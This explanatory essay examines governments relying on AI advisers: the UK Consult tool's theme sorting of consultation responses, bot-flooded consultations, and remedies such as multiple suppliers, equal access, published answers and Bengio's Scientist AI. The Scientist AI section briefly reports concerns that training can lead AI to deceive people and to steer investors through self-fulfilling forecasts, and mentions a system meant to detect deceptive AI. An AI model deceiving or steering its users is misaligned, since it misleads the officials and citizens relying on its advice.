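Governments already use AI for a simpler task, sorting public comments. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales, received 50,114 responses to its call for evidence, about 48,000 of them through campaigns. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money*, its tool Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses into themes in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The government credits the tool with speeding up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator.

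*Consult*, a record published by the UK technology department (DSIT) in May 2025, describes the steps. An LLM, at that time GPT-4o, labels each response as for or against the proposal. It then extracts themes from batches of responses, merges similar ones and rewords them neutrally. Finally, it assigns each response to the themes that fit. Before this last step, the policy team running the consultation can add, edit or remove themes, as the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) explains. Officials therefore make the final choice of themes, and they often work in the department whose proposal the public is judging. But they start from the AI's list, so they can easily overlook a theme that it missed.

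The choice of themes can change the message even when every answer is counted correctly. The Commission asked which outcome mattered most to people, and 361 of those who chose "other" explained what they meant. Nationalisation was the most common theme, appearing in 19% of these answers. If the team had merged it into a broader theme called "ownership and governance", readers would not have known that people were asking the state to take over the companies.

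The government's main evidence for Consult's accuracy is weaker than it sounds. Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time, but Consult had two chances to match. A fairer comparison uses an overlap score from 0 to 1. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, which scored 0.74 against each other. This still suggests that Consult sorts about as well as people do.

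The Incubator for AI, which built Consult, tested it again on a consultation about disability benefits. Reviewers left its choice of themes unchanged for 73% of responses, but they saw that choice before making their own and took a median of 19 seconds per response. People who check this quickly may accept themes they would not have chosen themselves. The reviewers marked only 4.5% of responses as fitting none of the themes, which suggests that the list left out few subjects. But a response can fit a theme that is too broad to show what the person is asking for.

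The Commission's experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and campaign groups. That is reasonable for technical evidence, but it meant that organisations with the staff to write a long submission had a human reader, while most members of the public only had their responses labelled.

Counting themes also gives more influence to anyone who can send many responses. In a British consultation on vaping in 2023, 90,835 of the 118,756 responses came from bots, and all but two of these opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses In Failed Bid*. Officials removed them, and 79.6% of the remaining responses supported restrictions. With the bots included, support would have appeared to be about 19%. Chris Schmitz, a researcher quoted in Stokel-Walker's *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What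 Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (2026), suggests allowing each citizen to say only one thing. Enforcing that requires identity checks, which may put off real people.

### Several suppliers

None of these systems settles who owns a government's AI adviser or who may question it. The simplest protection against a single owner is to buy advice from several companies. An edit like those xAI made to Grok would then change only one company's answers, and the difference might alert the government.

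To do this, the ministry needs extra contracts, more security reviews, and staff who can work out why the answers differ. Long contracts would undo much of the benefit. Elena Simperl of the Open Data Institute warns governments against them because one model's lead over another is often temporary, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.

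A system that uses several models may still depend on one supplier. Britain's transport department has a tool that assigns a response to a theme only if most of its LLMs agree, but it uses Google's Gemini models, according to Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias*. Voting among these related models did not stop the tool from being consistently less accurate on responses from some demographic groups.

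Models from different companies also share mistakes. By the formula for the effective number of advisers, three advisers whose errors correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.5 independent ones.

### Equal access for parliament, the opposition and the courts

Equal access, as in the second ending of *AI 2027*, would prevent a government from having a better AI adviser than its challengers have. In practice, both sides would need the same version of the model and the same data, and each side's conversations would have to be kept private. If the finance ministry could read the opposition's questions, it would know in advance what criticisms the opposition was planning.

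Wider access would probably create bigger problems than the computing bill. Some of the data will be secret, such as a company's tax records or the state of a bank, and every additional user makes a leak more likely. Access also helps people with staff more than people without. A ministry with 200 economists can check an AI's estimate of a fuel tax, while an opposition spokesman with two assistants may have to trust it.

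Equal access spreads influence among politicians but doesn't reduce the supplier's influence. If the government, the opposition and the courts all use one AI adviser, its owner can mislead all of them. The AI could also end up reviewing its own recommendations in court. If a minister bans a product on the AI's advice and the company sues, the judge needs a human expert, or at least a different system, to help assess whether the ban was reasonable.

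### Published questions and answers

South Korea's dispute over Gemini showed how much an AI's answer can depend on how the question is asked. If governments had to publish their questions along with the AI's answers, anyone could ask the opposite question and compare the results.

Canada provided a partial test when it used models from four suppliers to analyse 64,600 responses to a consultation on AI policy and 32 expert papers. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist (2026) compared the official summary of the papers with summaries he made using ChatGPT and Perplexity. He concluded that the government had softened the experts' advice. The experts had warned that Canada was too slow to put its research to use, but the government's version listed many priorities as if they were equal. Officials, rather than the AI models, may have softened the advice.

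The problem occurred despite the use of four suppliers, and it came to light because the government had published the papers. Geist's comparison also relied on AI summaries, but readers can check it against those papers. The government had not published the public's responses, so outsiders could not check the summary of them in the same way.

Britain already requires departments to publish information about the algorithms they use, according to *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (Tennison, 2026). DSIT's record of the Consult tool lists its model, steps and known risks. But the record only describes the tool in general, so citizens can't use it to find out which themes officials removed from a particular consultation.

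If governments published every conversation immediately, a minister might not ask what would happen if a bank failed, or might ask on a private phone. Governments could instead publish estimates and the assumptions behind them immediately, and release the conversations years later. But publication would not reveal a slant the AI acquired in training unless somebody compared many answers, and it would not reveal questions that ministers never thought to ask.

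### Scientist AI

The other three remedies take the adviser as it is, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a different kind. Its Scientist AI would explain and predict without having goals of its own. The team, led by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, fears that training AI to imitate and please people can lead to deception.

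Scientist AI has two parts. One produces theories that could explain the data, and the other uses the theories to answer questions with probabilities. Suppose it considers two theories about how quickly the sea is rising. It gives one a probability of 70%, and on that theory a sea wall has a 90% chance of lasting thirty years. On the other theory the chance is 40%. Its answer would be

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75%.

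A follow-up paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), explains how training might keep the system from acquiring goals. The system learns to treat "a minister said the wall is safe" as a fact about the minister, not about the wall. Training also never rewards it for what happens in the world after it answers. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), Bengio's non-profit LawZero says that under stated conditions such training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. To cause serious harm, the system would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers, and nothing in the training encourages that.

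Bengio and colleagues also want to prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. Their system can predict what would happen if it did not exist or had no effect on the world. In the earlier currency example, this would remove the AI's reason to steer investors, but investors would still react to a published forecast. The proposal therefore includes a guardrail that withholds predictions with harmful effects, and someone has to decide which effects count as harmful.

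All this remains a proposal, because LawZero was still building Scientist AI in November 2026, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Bengio wants it to supervise other AI systems and says it must be at least as smart as they are, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. It will be expensive, because that would mean training it on the same scale as the leading models. Canada has promised C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*.

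If Scientist AI works, it would suit the role of government adviser well, because it would predict the effects of each policy and leave the choice to ministers, much as the IPCC does. Like any oracle, it would still leave power with whoever controls access to it. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection that still needs independent checks.

### A climate fund with three advisers

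Suppose an international fund has $100 million to protect a poor coastal country from floods. It can build a sea wall for the port, or set up flood warnings and shelters for the villages. It asks three AIs from different companies, and all three give about the same estimates for the next thirty years.

| | Damage prevented | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Sea wall | $400 million | 200 |
| Warnings and shelters | $50 million | 900 |

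Two of the AIs nevertheless recommend the wall and the other recommends the shelters, because they value a death differently. In their published answers, the two that prefer the wall use $400,000, a figure scaled to local incomes, so the wall is worth 400 + 200 × 0.4 = $480 million and the shelters 50 + 900 × 0.4 = $410 million. The other AI uses $10 million per death everywhere, which makes the wall worth $2.4 billion and the shelters $9.05 billion. The shelters are worth more whenever a death is valued above $500,000.

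If the fund's board took a majority vote, it would settle a moral question by counting companies, and it might mistake the result for evidence that the wall does more good. With equal access, the country's opposition could find the $500,000 figure and ask the board to defend its choice. A Scientist AI would supply only the table, with probabilities, and the board would have to say how much a villager's life should count. The board could ask port workers and villagers to discuss this through the Habermas Machine, but the common ground they find may depend on whether the group has four port workers and one villager or the reverse.

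If the AIs instead disagree about a fact, such as whether the shelters would prevent 300 deaths or 900, the board should check records from past floods before averaging the two numbers.

Now suppose all three AIs recommend the shelters and the same ten sites, but are wrong about the sites because they rely on the same satellite map. The map records treetops as ground, so the land looks three metres higher than it is. Having three suppliers doesn't help, and the opposition gets the same answer from the same AIs. A Scientist AI would treat the height as a reading from the map, not as a fact, but this helps only if its data contain some reason to doubt the map. Publication offers the best chance of catching the error, because anyone who knows the area can compare the stated heights with the land.

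A villager might write to the fund that one of the sites floods every year. A tool like Consult could count the comment with 2,000 others under "flood risk". Counting themes shows what many people are worried about, but a single comment from someone who knows the place is enough to catch this mistake if an official reads it. The fund could also send a surveyor to the ten sites. A surveyor would probably cost less than a fourth AI adviser and would not depend on the same map.
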